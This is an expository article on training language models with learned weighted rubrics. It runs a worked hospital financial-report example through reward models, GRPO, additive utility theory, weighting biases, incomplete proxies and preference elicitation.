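# Learning Weighted Rubrics as a Proxy for What a Stakeholder Values

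## What is being learned, and the terms needed to describe it

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, with points attached to each. The term comes from educational measurement (Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). Researchers now use rubrics to judge and train large language models, which are programs that produce text from written instructions. A learned rubric is written by a language model that researchers have trained to produce a new rubric for each task. The aim is for the total scores to rank finished work as the person who asked for it would.

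Suppose a hospital manager asks a language model for a financial report. Her request is a few lines long and leaves out most of what she cares about. She doesn't mention that the revenue totals must match the hospital's accounts, that she wants recommendations she can act on, or that a wrong figure would bother her more than a dull layout. A person or a model has to work these things out and put them in a form that a computer can use to score the report.

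*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026), a paper on training a model to write rubrics, includes one for a healthcare financial report. The nine criteria and their points come from that rubric, but the manager is invented. The two right-hand columns show scores assigned by hand to an imagined report.

| Part | Criterion | Points | Checked by | Score (0 to 1) | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
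| Structure | Valid Word file | 10 | Code | 1 | 10 |
| Structure | Required sections present | 10 | Code | 1 | 10 |
| Structure | Includes a chart or table | 5 | Code | 1 | 5 |
| Correctness | Revenue totals match the source | 20 | Code | 1 | 20 |
| Correctness | Figures internally consistent | 15 | Language model and code | 0.6 | 9 |
| Correctness | Top three revenue and expense categories correctly identified | 15 | Language model | 0.8 | 12 |
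| Quality | Professional tone | 10 | Language model | 0.9 | 9 |
| Quality | Actionable recommendations | 10 | Language model | 0.5 | 5 |
| Quality | Polished formatting | 5 | Language model | 0.8 | 4 |
| Total | | 100 | | | 84 |

The imagined report has the right revenue totals but loses six points because a departmental subtotal disagrees with a table three pages later. It lists one minor expense among the top three. Half of its recommendations are like "control costs", which nobody can act on.

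The manager is the stakeholder, the person or organisation whose judgment of the output counts. Her true utility, written $U^*$, is the function that would rank any set of reports as she would. Nobody observes it, and she could not write it down. The score of 84 is a value of the proxy utility, written $\hat{u}$, which is the computable score used in place of $U^*$. Each row of the table holds one criterion, a checkable statement about the output. A criterion's weight is its share of the 100 points, and its verifier is the code rule or language model that scores the report on that row. The worker is the model that wrote the report. Human experts wrote this rubric, which makes it a gold rubric, a reference for judging the output of a rubric writer. A rubric writer is a model that researchers train to produce rubrics.

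For a task $x$, an output $y$ and a rubric with $M$ criteria, the score is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{u}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \, v_j(x, y)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $v_j(x, y)$ is its verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The weights also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so 20 points becomes 0.20 and the imagined report scores 0.84.

Masters and colleagues told their experts that each criterion should name something observable, such as "report contains 3–5 recommendations" rather than "output is good". Code or a language model should be able to check it reliably, and it should give partial credit where that makes sense. It should also overlap as little as possible with other criteria, which is harder to achieve than it looks. In the rubric above, a single wrong revenue total can fail the comparison with the source and also make the figures inconsistent with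 each other. A report could then lose up to 35 points for one mistake, although the rubric assigns 20 to wrong totals.

### Why order is enough for choosing, and where it has to hold

The manager has no figure of 0.84 in her head. What she can do is say which of two reports she would rather have, so the natural test of a proxy is whether it puts reports in her order. Masters and colleagues call a system functionally aligned when, for any two outputs $y_i$ and $y_j$ that it produces,

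$$\hat{u}(y_i \mid x) > \hat{u}(y_j \mid x) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U^*(y_i \mid x) > U^*(y_j \mid x).$$

Picking the best of several reports only requires comparing their scores. Suppose a second report earns full marks on every row except the revenue totals, where it scores zero. Its total is 80 points, so the first report wins with 84, and it would still win if we squared or halved both scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes the general argument that a learned score is enough for picking outputs as long as it is a strictly increasing function of the true score.

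Ranking reports correctly is a different requirement from closely matching their true utilities. Masters and colleagues also define a "utility gap", the average squared difference between $U^*$ and $\hat{u}$, and describe shrinking it as the goal of alignment research. A proxy can have a small utility gap and still rank reports incorrectly. Suppose two reports have true utilities of 0.81 and 0.79, and a proxy scores them 0.79 and 0.81. The utility gap is only 0.0004, but the order is wrong. If the true utilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, and a second proxy gives scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is about 300 times larger but the order is right. The second proxy is better for choosing between reports.

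Knowing the order of outputs from worst to best is not enough to compare workers by their average scores. Suppose one worker always writes a middling report, while another writes an excellent report half the time and an unusable one the other half. If an excellent report scores 1 and an unusable one scores 0, the second worker averages 0.5. The first worker has the higher average if a middling report scores 0.8, but the lower average if it scores 0.2, even though the order of the three reports is the same in both cases. Masters and colleagues write that optimising an order-preserving proxy yields the same best policy as optimising $U^*$. This holds for a worker that can always produce the single best output, but not for every comparison between imperfect workers.

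The other condition concerns which reports the order has to cover. The rubric needs to correctly rank the documents that this worker is likely to write on this task, since no finite rubric will correctly rank every conceivable document. The guarantee that Masters and colleagues prove is similarly limited to the outputs that the sampling procedure can draw. They warn that changing the procedure, for instance by drawing more candidates or sampling more randomly, changes that set.

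In the hospital example, suppose someone tests the rubric on reports from a weak worker, which often leaves out sections and gets totals wrong. The 75 points for structure and correctness largely determine the ranking, and the rubric agrees well with the manager. Now a stronger worker takes over and earns all 75 points on every report, so those points no longer affect the ranking. The ranking now depends entirely on tone, recommendations and formatting, which language models judge and which the earlier test hardly covered. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary reward models. Accuracy on a benchmark's set of outputs can mislead when the model in training writes quite different ones.

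### The alternative: a direct reward model

The usual way to learn a proxy has no criteria in it at all. Researchers collect preference pairs, each made of two outputs for one task and a label for the better one, and train a model to give every output a single number. This is a direct reward model. Most of them rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have used to rank sports teams from match results. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

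$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers report $A$ to report $B$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If $r(A) = 1.5$ and $r(B) = 0.4$, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives 0.75. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In this example, a label in favour of $A$ produces a small loss ($-\ln 0.75$, about 0.29), while a label in favour of $B$ produces a larger one (about 1.39), which moves the scores closer together or reverses their order. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

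Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every output has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two outputs follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, 0.75 means that three in four annotators would pick $A$. With a single stakeholder, such as the hospital manager, the randomness has to represent inconsistency in her own choices. Sun and colleagues also note that each output usually appears in few comparisons. A chess player or a chatbot on a public leaderboard is compared with many opponents, whereas a typical output in a preference dataset is compared with only one, so the reward model has to apply what it learns from one text to another.

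Sun and colleagues also argue that Bradley-Terry is optional, since a reward model only needs to get the order right and an ordinary classifier can do that too. Both the rubric and the reward model can rank the first report above the second. The difference that matters here is that the manager can read and dispute the nine rows behind the rubric's 84, whereas the reward model gives only its score of 1.5.

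### How scores become training

A proxy can do more than pick among finished reports. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the worker itself, so that it writes high-scoring reports more often. Much of the work on rubrics does this with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one task the worker writes a group of outputs. The proxy scores them all, and each output gets an "advantage", its score $r_i$ measured against the rest of the group:

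$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four reports with scores of 0.84, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.50 have a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of about 0.137, which gives advantages of roughly 1.1, 0.8, −0.5 and −1.4. The update makes the wording of the first two reports more probable and that of the last two less probable. Clipping limits how much a single update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself. The older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about the same size as the worker, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it does not need that network. The same procedure can train a rubric writer. The group is then a set of rubrics for one task, and the score measures how well each rubric worked.

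*RePO* (2025) notes that because advantages are relative, a group in which all outputs earn the same score provides no training signal. When scores are close, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their differences. If the four reports' scores had differed by a tenth as much, their advantages would have been unchanged. This helps when the small differences are real, but it amplifies noise when they come from a language model judging tone a little differently on each reading.

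The gaps between scores also affect how quickly a model trains. Razin and colleagues prove that when a proxy barely separates the outputs a model is likely to write, training is slow however accurate the ranking. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. They also construct cases in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong. That second proof is for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each possible output, but their experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters suggest the same. A rubric made only of criteria that every report passes or every report fails is the extreme case, because it gives every report the same score.

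### From grading to rewarding, and three separate jobs

GRPO first succeeded on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A financial report has no final answer to compare with a key, and researchers began using rubrics in training largely to score this kind of work.

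Written principles had already served as training signals by then. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) begins its history with Constitutional AI in 2022, in which one fixed list of principles guided a model's feedback on every kind of request, followed by Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned written rules into rewards for safe behaviour. Rubrics written for a single task came from evaluation. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, grades models on 5,000 clinical conversations using detailed rubrics written by physicians. In the same year, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used scores from rubrics of this kind as the reward in GRPO, with 16 responses to each prompt. One of its reward formulas is the weighted sum above, except that each criterion is scored yes or no and the sum is divided by the total of the weights,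 so that prompts with long and short rubrics stay comparable. A mathematics problem with a known answer fits the same formula, as a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer is correct.

Their rubrics came from off-the-shelf language models, which they prompted but did not train to write rubrics. Training the model that writes the rubric is the newer idea. A rubric score depends on three jobs, any of which can go wrong on its own: writing the criteria, weighting them and verifying whether each is met. Shan and Shao formally divide the work in much the same way, into a generator, an evaluator for each criterion and a rule for combining the results.

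If the manager cares most about how this year compares with last year's budget, the rubric in the table fails because no row mentions that comparison. The error is in the written criteria, so better weights or more accurate verifiers won't fix it.

A small error in the weights alone can also reverse a ranking. If 3 points move from revenue totals to recommendations, the first report, which has the correct totals, drops from 84 to 82.5, while the second, which has the wrong ones, rises from 80 to 83 and now ranks higher. Experts do differ by this much. When Masters and colleagues had two annotators write rubrics for each of 20 tasks, the annotators' weights differed by 3.2 points on average.

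Verifying is the job readers of a rubric most easily forget, because the rubric shows what to check but not how well the check works. In the hospital rubric, code alone decides 45 of the 100 points, a language model alone decides 40, and the two share the remaining 15. Across all the gold rubrics in *ARCANE*, language models judge 1,931 of the 2,601 criteria, or about 74%. A judge that overrates confident prose will give the vague recommendations full marks, and the manager cannot detect this by reading the criteria, even if she agrees with all of them.

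## When a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences

Even with perfect verifiers, a rubric can rank reports wrongly because its score is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum can't represent some preferences. Long before anyone used rubrics to train language models, economists and decision analysts worked out which preferences it can represent.

### From an ordering to a sum

A sum can only represent the manager's preferences if she has a consistent ordering. Masters and colleagues assume that her preferences are complete, so she can compare any two reports (and may find them equally good), and transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she preferred C to A instead, no scores could match her choices, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C. Masters and colleagues cite critiques showing that transitivity systematically fails in realistic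 settings. They raise this against Bradley-Terry reward models, but a rubric score depends on transitivity just as much.

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that a continuous utility function exists for preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if A is better than B, anything close enough to A is also better than B. The set of options must also meet a technical condition, one version of which is that the set has no gaps and some countable list of options comes arbitrarily close to every other option. In the standard example of failure, a manager would never give up the slightest accuracy for any amount of polish, with both measured on a continuous scale, and no utility function represents her preferences.

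This problem does not arise for reports, because a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can write only finitely many of them. Completeness and transitivity are then enough to represent the preferences numerically, since one can number the reports from worst to best. If verifiers score accuracy and polish in steps of 0.1, a weighted sum can represent even the uncompromising manager's preferences, as long as accuracy has more than ten times the weight of polish.

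Numbering reports from worst to best doesn't make the number a sum over attributes, the separate aspects of a report that the manager cares about. That takes a further condition called preferential independence. Debreu set it out in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which first appeared in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard part of decision analysis in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. When two reports differ in some attributes and match in the rest, the manager's choice between them must not depend on the level at which they match. Let $a$ and $b$ be two settings of any subset of the attributes, and let $c$ and $d$ be two settings of the remaining ones. Then

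$$(a, c) \succeq (b, c) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (a, d) \succeq (b, d),$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". Any sum has this property. If $U(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the terms for the shared attributes cancel when we subtract one report's utility from the other's, so $c$ and $d$ make no difference.

Conversely, Debreu's theorem guarantees that an additive utility exists if at least three attributes affect the preferences, every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest, the preferences are continuous, and each attribute varies without gaps. This utility is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. With only two attributes, independence is not enough, so Keeney and Raiffa add a condition on how the person trades one against the other.

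A rubric is more restrictive than this, because it replaces each curve $f_j$ with a weight times a verifier's score. Half marks for recommendations must be worth half as much to the manager as full marks. If she thinks half-actionable recommendations are nearly useless, the verifier should score them at 0.1 instead of 0.5, or the sum will be wrong even though her preferences are additive.

Yes/no criteria raise another difficulty because they have gaps. Gonzales notes that the standard versions of these theorems rule out discrete attributes. For such attributes, independence is necessary but no longer sufficient. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published a counterexample in 1959 that translates into five yes/no criteria, A to E. Suppose the manager prefers a report that meets A and C to one that meets only D. She also prefers A and D to B and C, C and D to A and E, and B and E to A, C and D.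 Independence permits all four preferences together. But across the four comparisons, the preferred reports meet A, C and D twice each and B and E once each, and so do the rejected reports. Any set of weights therefore gives the two groups the same total, whereas weights that matched her preferences would give the preferred reports a higher total.

### A case that no weights can fit

Patterns like that are hard to find, because testing for them takes many comparisons. A direct failure of independence is easier to see. Suppose the manager values recommendations when the revenue totals are correct, but thinks they do harm when the totals are wrong, since she might cut the budget of the wrong department. Her utilities are:

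| | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct totals | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Wrong totals | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Let $w_R$ be the weight on recommendations. In a weighted sum, adding recommendations changes the score by $w_R$ whatever the totals are. The first row requires $w_R > 0$ and the second requires $w_R < 0$, so no weight satisfies both. Collecting more of her preferences won't help, and neither will any rescaling that keeps the order.

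The hospital rubric contains this mistake. In the previous section, a report with wrong revenue totals and full marks on everything else scored 80. Deleting its recommendations would lower the score to 70, but this manager would prefer the report without them.

How much this matters depends on how often the worker gets the totals wrong. With a positive $w_R$ and a larger weight on totals, the sum orders five of the six pairs correctly and misorders only the pair in which both reports have wrong totals. A worker that always gets the totals right never produces that pair, but if a worker often gets them wrong, training on the sum teaches it to add recommendations to reports that are better without them.

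### Repairs and what they cost

The next table applies several repairs to a small rubric with 60 points for correct totals and 40 for recommendations.

| Report | Manager's utility | Plain sum | Gate | Product | Conditional penalty | Conditional criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with recommendations | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct, without | 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
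| Wrong, without | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, with recommendations | 0.0 | 40 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

A gate is a check that a report must pass to earn any points. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, multiply the weighted sum by 0 or 1 so that meeting optional criteria cannot make up for failing essential ones. In their system, which trains a model to answer questions about images, an answer gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The full system beat training on checkable final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but the gate was one of several changes.

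For the hospital manager, a gate on totals stops a wrong report from earning points for its recommendations. But it also gives both wrong reports zero, so the score cannot reflect her preference between them. If every report in a GRPO group fails the gate, the worker gets no training signal from that group. Verifier errors also do more harm with gates. If five gates each wrongly fail 5% of good reports, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good reports score zero. This is a reason to use gates mainly where code can do the checking, as it can for revenue totals. Masters and colleagues call the first part of their rubrics a "Gate", but their formula adds its points to the rest, so an invalid Word file loses 10 points and can still score 90.

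*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a less severe version for medical consultations. It sorts criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the three correctness rows of the hospital rubric, worth 50 points in total, form one group. Under a plain sum, raising the chance of correct revenue totals by 10 percentage points adds 2 points to the expected score. Under grouping, if the other two criteria each hold with probability 0.8, independently of each other, the gain is $50 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 3.2$ points. If they each hold with probability 0.3, the gain is only 0.45 points, so the worker earns most by completing a group that it has nearly finished.

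Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels all the group's points if the answer does something such as delay urgent care. This lets the rubric penalize harm that no criterion mentions. But the group scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a failure in another.

A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight. Adding one doesn't by itself solve the manager's problem, because a fixed deduction is still part of a sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that awards a penalty's points when the output avoids the fault, which only shifts every score by the same amount. To solve the problem, the penalty has to depend on a combination, such as "makes recommendations based on wrong totals", and exceed the points that recommendations earn. In the table, the penalty is 50 points and recommendations earn 40. Scores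 can then fall below zero. Some formulas replace negative scores with zero, so they no longer rank the worst reports against each other. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, lets one confirmed violation cancel all the credit an answer has earned from its positive criteria and its final answer.

Multiplying scores looks like an obvious way to make one attribute depend on another, but it changes less than it seems to. The product column scores correct totals at 1 and wrong ones at 0.1, and recommendations at 1 and their absence at 0.6. It gets the last pair wrong, just as the sum does. As long as every factor is positive, the logarithm of a product is a sum with the same order, so a product fails wherever every sum fails. What the manager needs is a term that raises the value of recommendations only when the totals are correct. With $T$ and $R$ equal to 1 or 0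 for correct totals and recommendations,

$$U = 0.1 + 0.5\,T - 0.1\,R + 0.5\,T R$$

reproduces all four of her utilities.

Conditional criteria do the same thing in words. The last column gives 60 points for correct totals, 40 for recommendations based on correct totals and 10 for leaving recommendations out when the totals are wrong. The score is still a sum, but the criteria describe combinations. This makes the rubric longer, and the verifier has to check two things at once. Nine attributes form 36 pairs, and an expert would have to decide which pairs interact.

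Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, record such dependencies in a graph. One criterion can be a prerequisite for another, or it can determine whether another applies at all. When a prerequisite probably fails, the dependent criterion keeps only part of its credit:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big( \hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ is the adjusted score, and the product runs over the criteria $j$ on which $i$ depends. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit left for $i$ if $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that no longer applies. If the judge gives recommendations full marks but puts the chance of correct totals at 0.1, a strong prerequisite leaves $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ of the credit,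 or 2.8 of the 10 points. Because this is still above zero, the adjustment reduces the manager's problem but doesn't reverse the preference. Reversing it would require adding a penalty to the graph that applies only when the totals are wrong.

Lv and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with each form of score and tested them on health, writing and legal benchmarks. The models averaged 66.4 and 66.6 when trained with the plain sum, 64.0 and 64.1 with all-or-nothing gates, and 72.6 and 73.9 with the graph that gives partial credit. The researchers argue that strict gates are brittle when judges make mistakes. The result is stronger evidence against gating many criteria on uncertain judgments than against using a single gate that code can check.

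### A weight needs a range

Even if the manager's preferences are additive, the weights have no meaning until someone specifies what the worst and best scores stand for. If $v_j$ runs from 0 at the worst level of an attribute to 1 at the best, then $w_j$ is the value of moving from worst to best. Formatting might deserve 5 points if the worst case is uneven spacing, but far more if the worst case is a file she can't read. Asking her whether formatting is "important" doesn't reveal which worst case she has in mind.

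Swing weighting bases each weight on how much the manager values moving that attribute from its worst level to its best. The analyst describes a report that is at its worst on every attribute and asks her which attribute she would raise to its best level first. She gives that improvement 100 points and rates the others relative to it. Suppose she gives 100 to correcting the totals, 50 to adding actionable recommendations and 25 to fixing uneven spacing. Dividing by the sum of 175 gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the worst formatting were an unreadable file instead of uneven spacing, she might give fixing it 90, and the weights would become 0.42, 0.21 and 0.38.

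The same questions can reveal an interaction. The manager with the utilities above would refuse to add recommendations to a report that is at its worst on everything, because its totals are wrong, but she would gladly add them to a report with correct totals. No single weight can be right for an improvement whose value changes sign with the starting point.

People don't adjust their weights enough for attribute ranges, even when asked carefully. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments comparing three methods. Direct ratings of importance didn't change with the range at all. Swing weights and weights from explicit trade-offs did, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested, although the error was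 smaller when researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people gave ratios directly. Anyone who writes a rubric by dividing 100 points according to importance is using the method that did worst in the 1995 experiments.

A criterion's influence on the total also depends on the range of scores the verifier gives. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ as the difference between a judge's average score when an output meets the criterion and when it doesn't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, $w_k \Delta_k$. If a judge gives professional reports 0.9 for tone and unprofessional ones 0.6, the 10 points for tone move the total by only 3 on average, while a code check that returns 0 or 1 uses its full weight.

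Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, with Mistral-7B as the judge. This correction made the rankings worse. The share of groups of outputs with every pair in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

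### Splitting a criterion changes its weight

The number of criteria can also change the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues attribute it to attention, since spelled-out attributes come to mind more easily.

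*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes another mechanism, in which people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. Suppose the manager thinks that recommendations and formatting each deserve half the points. If a rubric has one row for recommendations and three for formatting (fonts, spacing and headings), an equal division across rows gives formatting 75%. She might lower that only to 65%, even though she still thinks formatting deserves half.

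The effect of splitting an attribute is less reliable for individuals than the averages suggest. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reanalysed data from earlier experiments and argued that averages over large groups don't describe what individuals do. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. It is therefore safer to expect splitting to change the total than to correct for it by a fixed amount.

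If a rubric gives every row equal weight, splitting one row into three triples its weight relative to every other row. One precaution is to weight the broad parts first and then divide each part's points among its criteria. Masters and colleagues do something similar by asking their experts to put 20–30% of the weight on structure, 40–50% on correctness and 20–30% on quality. With these targets, adding three formatting rows doesn't take points away from correctness. But the targets are the same for every task, so they don't reflect how much each improvement is worth to a particular stakeholder.

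### When the rubric leaves something out

So far the rubric has included every attribute the manager cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a proxy leaves some out. In the paper's model, a person values $L$ attributes, but the proxy depends on only $J < L$ of them. An optimiser then changes the attributes to maximise the proxy. True utility rises strictly and continuously with every attribute, and the proxy does so with every attribute it includes. A resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$, forces trade-offs because $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.

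Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

This isn't always harmful, since gains in the included attributes may outweigh losses in the omitted ones. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is harmful. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, optimisation ends with utility below $u$ if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition holds, for example, when attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and increasing any attribute brings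 less and less benefit per unit of resource.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes. True utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same formulas can describe the hospital report. Suppose the rubric covers accuracy and recommendations but omits the budget comparison and the explanation of the figures. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero.

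| Stage | Accuracy | Recommendations | Budget comparison | Explanation | Rubric score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rubric score rises throughout training. True utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, so a check halfway through would suggest that the rubric was working.

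Actual rubrics differ from this model in ways that can soften the result. The result requires the attributes to compete for something scarce, such as the length of the report or the worker's effort, so the omission does less damage if a more careful worker improves the budget comparison along with the totals. Training also usually stops well before the proxy reaches its maximum. Finally, rubric criteria have ceilings, whereas the theorem's proxy always increases with more of an attribute. Once a report has "3–5 recommendations", a sixth earns no points, so the worker has no reason to sacrifice the budget comparison for it, although the rubric still doesn't reward keeping the comparison.

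Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute constant. True utility then rises whenever the score on a suitable proxy rises, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. The second is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, which is $1/(2s_i)$ in the example. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for accuracy and recommendations and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the rubric covers the right pair. Midway, all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and increasing the original pair further lowers true utility.

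They prove that a proxy built on the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement near the current state if the optimiser wastes no resources. The person then has to update the proxy before the optimiser moves too far. The manager's rubric should therefore cover what she would most like this worker to improve now, and someone should revise it as the worker's reports change.

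## Collecting evidence of what the stakeholder values

Whoever writes or revises the hospital rubric needs evidence of what the manager wants. The manager, or an expert standing in for her, can write criteria, score reports, pick the better of two, rank a batch, or answer questions before the worker starts.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it costs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rubric | Criteria and weights, in words | An expert's time on every task | Anything the expert didn't think of |
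| Score | How much better one report is than another | One reading per report | Reasons, and shifts in how she uses the scale |
| Preference pair | Which of two reports is better | Two readings for one label | Reasons, and the size of the difference |
| Ranking | The order of a whole batch | Keeping several reports in mind at once | Reasons, and the gaps between reports |
| Answer to a question | A need, before any report exists | Her attention, before she has seen any benefit | Anything nobody asked about |

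For a rubric, each preference pair is a constraint on the weights. If the manager prefers report $A$ to report $B$, then

$$\sum_j w_j \,\big(v_j(A) - v_j(B)\big) > 0.$$

Suppose report $A$ has correct revenue totals and half marks for recommendations, $B$ has wrong totals and full marks for recommendations, and they score the same on every other row. If the stakeholder chooses $A$, we learn only that totals deserve more than half the weight of recommendations. The hospital rubric's 20 and 10 points satisfy that, but so would 6 and 10. If she also scores the reports 84 and 69 out of 100, we get the much tighter constraint $w_T - 0.5\,w_R = 0.15$. Ranking five reports gives ten pairwise comparisons and requires her to read only five documents, while ten separate pairs could require twenty. But if she chose $A$ for a budget comparison that no row mentions, we would wrongly attribute her preference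 to the totals, whether we collected choices, scores or rankings.

Scores carry the most information in principle, but people don't use them consistently. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models side by side, rank them, and rate each conversation from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the one that person had just given. The average Kendall's tau was 0.57. Tau is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones, so 0.57 means that roughly four in five pairs of models were in the same order, ignoring ties. The favourite model was the same in both rankings in 68.8% of trials.

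People's choices can also reflect things they wouldn't write into a rubric. In the same experiment, every extra 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Flattery and excessive agreement were associated with higher ratings even after the researchers controlled for length. If the manager keeps picking the longer report, we can't tell from the labels whether she values length or is swayed by it without valuing it. Comparisons can still suggest useful criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), criteria drawn from pairs of responses often supplemented human-written rubrics by requiring evidence and discouraging padding.

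### How experts write gold rubrics

An expert who writes a rubric gives the reasons directly. Masters and colleagues collected gold rubrics for 219 tasks from GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional work that produces files such as spreadsheets and reports. They left out tasks with file types their system couldn't handle, such as audio, and held out 44 of the 219 for testing.

The experts aimed for 9 to 12 criteria per rubric, divided into the same three stages as the hospital example (structure, correctness and quality). They wrote 2,601 criteria, about 12 per rubric, and language models judge roughly three quarters of them. Under the guidance, structure and quality should each get 20–30% of the weight, but the experts didn't always follow this. The gold rubric for a task about assigning tables to vendors gives structure 5% and quality 42%.

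On the 20 tasks that two annotators shared, their Cohen's kappa on which criteria to include was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed 91% of the time on whether code or a language model should do the checking. Their weights differed by an average of 3.2 points. With 100 points divided among 12 criteria, the average criterion has about 8 points, so the average difference is more than a third of a criterion's weight. A senior annotator settled the differences.

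These figures don't show whether the two annotators' rubrics would rank the same reports in the same order, or whether either rubric would rank reports as the person who commissioned the work would. Both annotators had the same guidance and neither was the hospital manager, so they could agree perfectly and still both forget the budget comparison.

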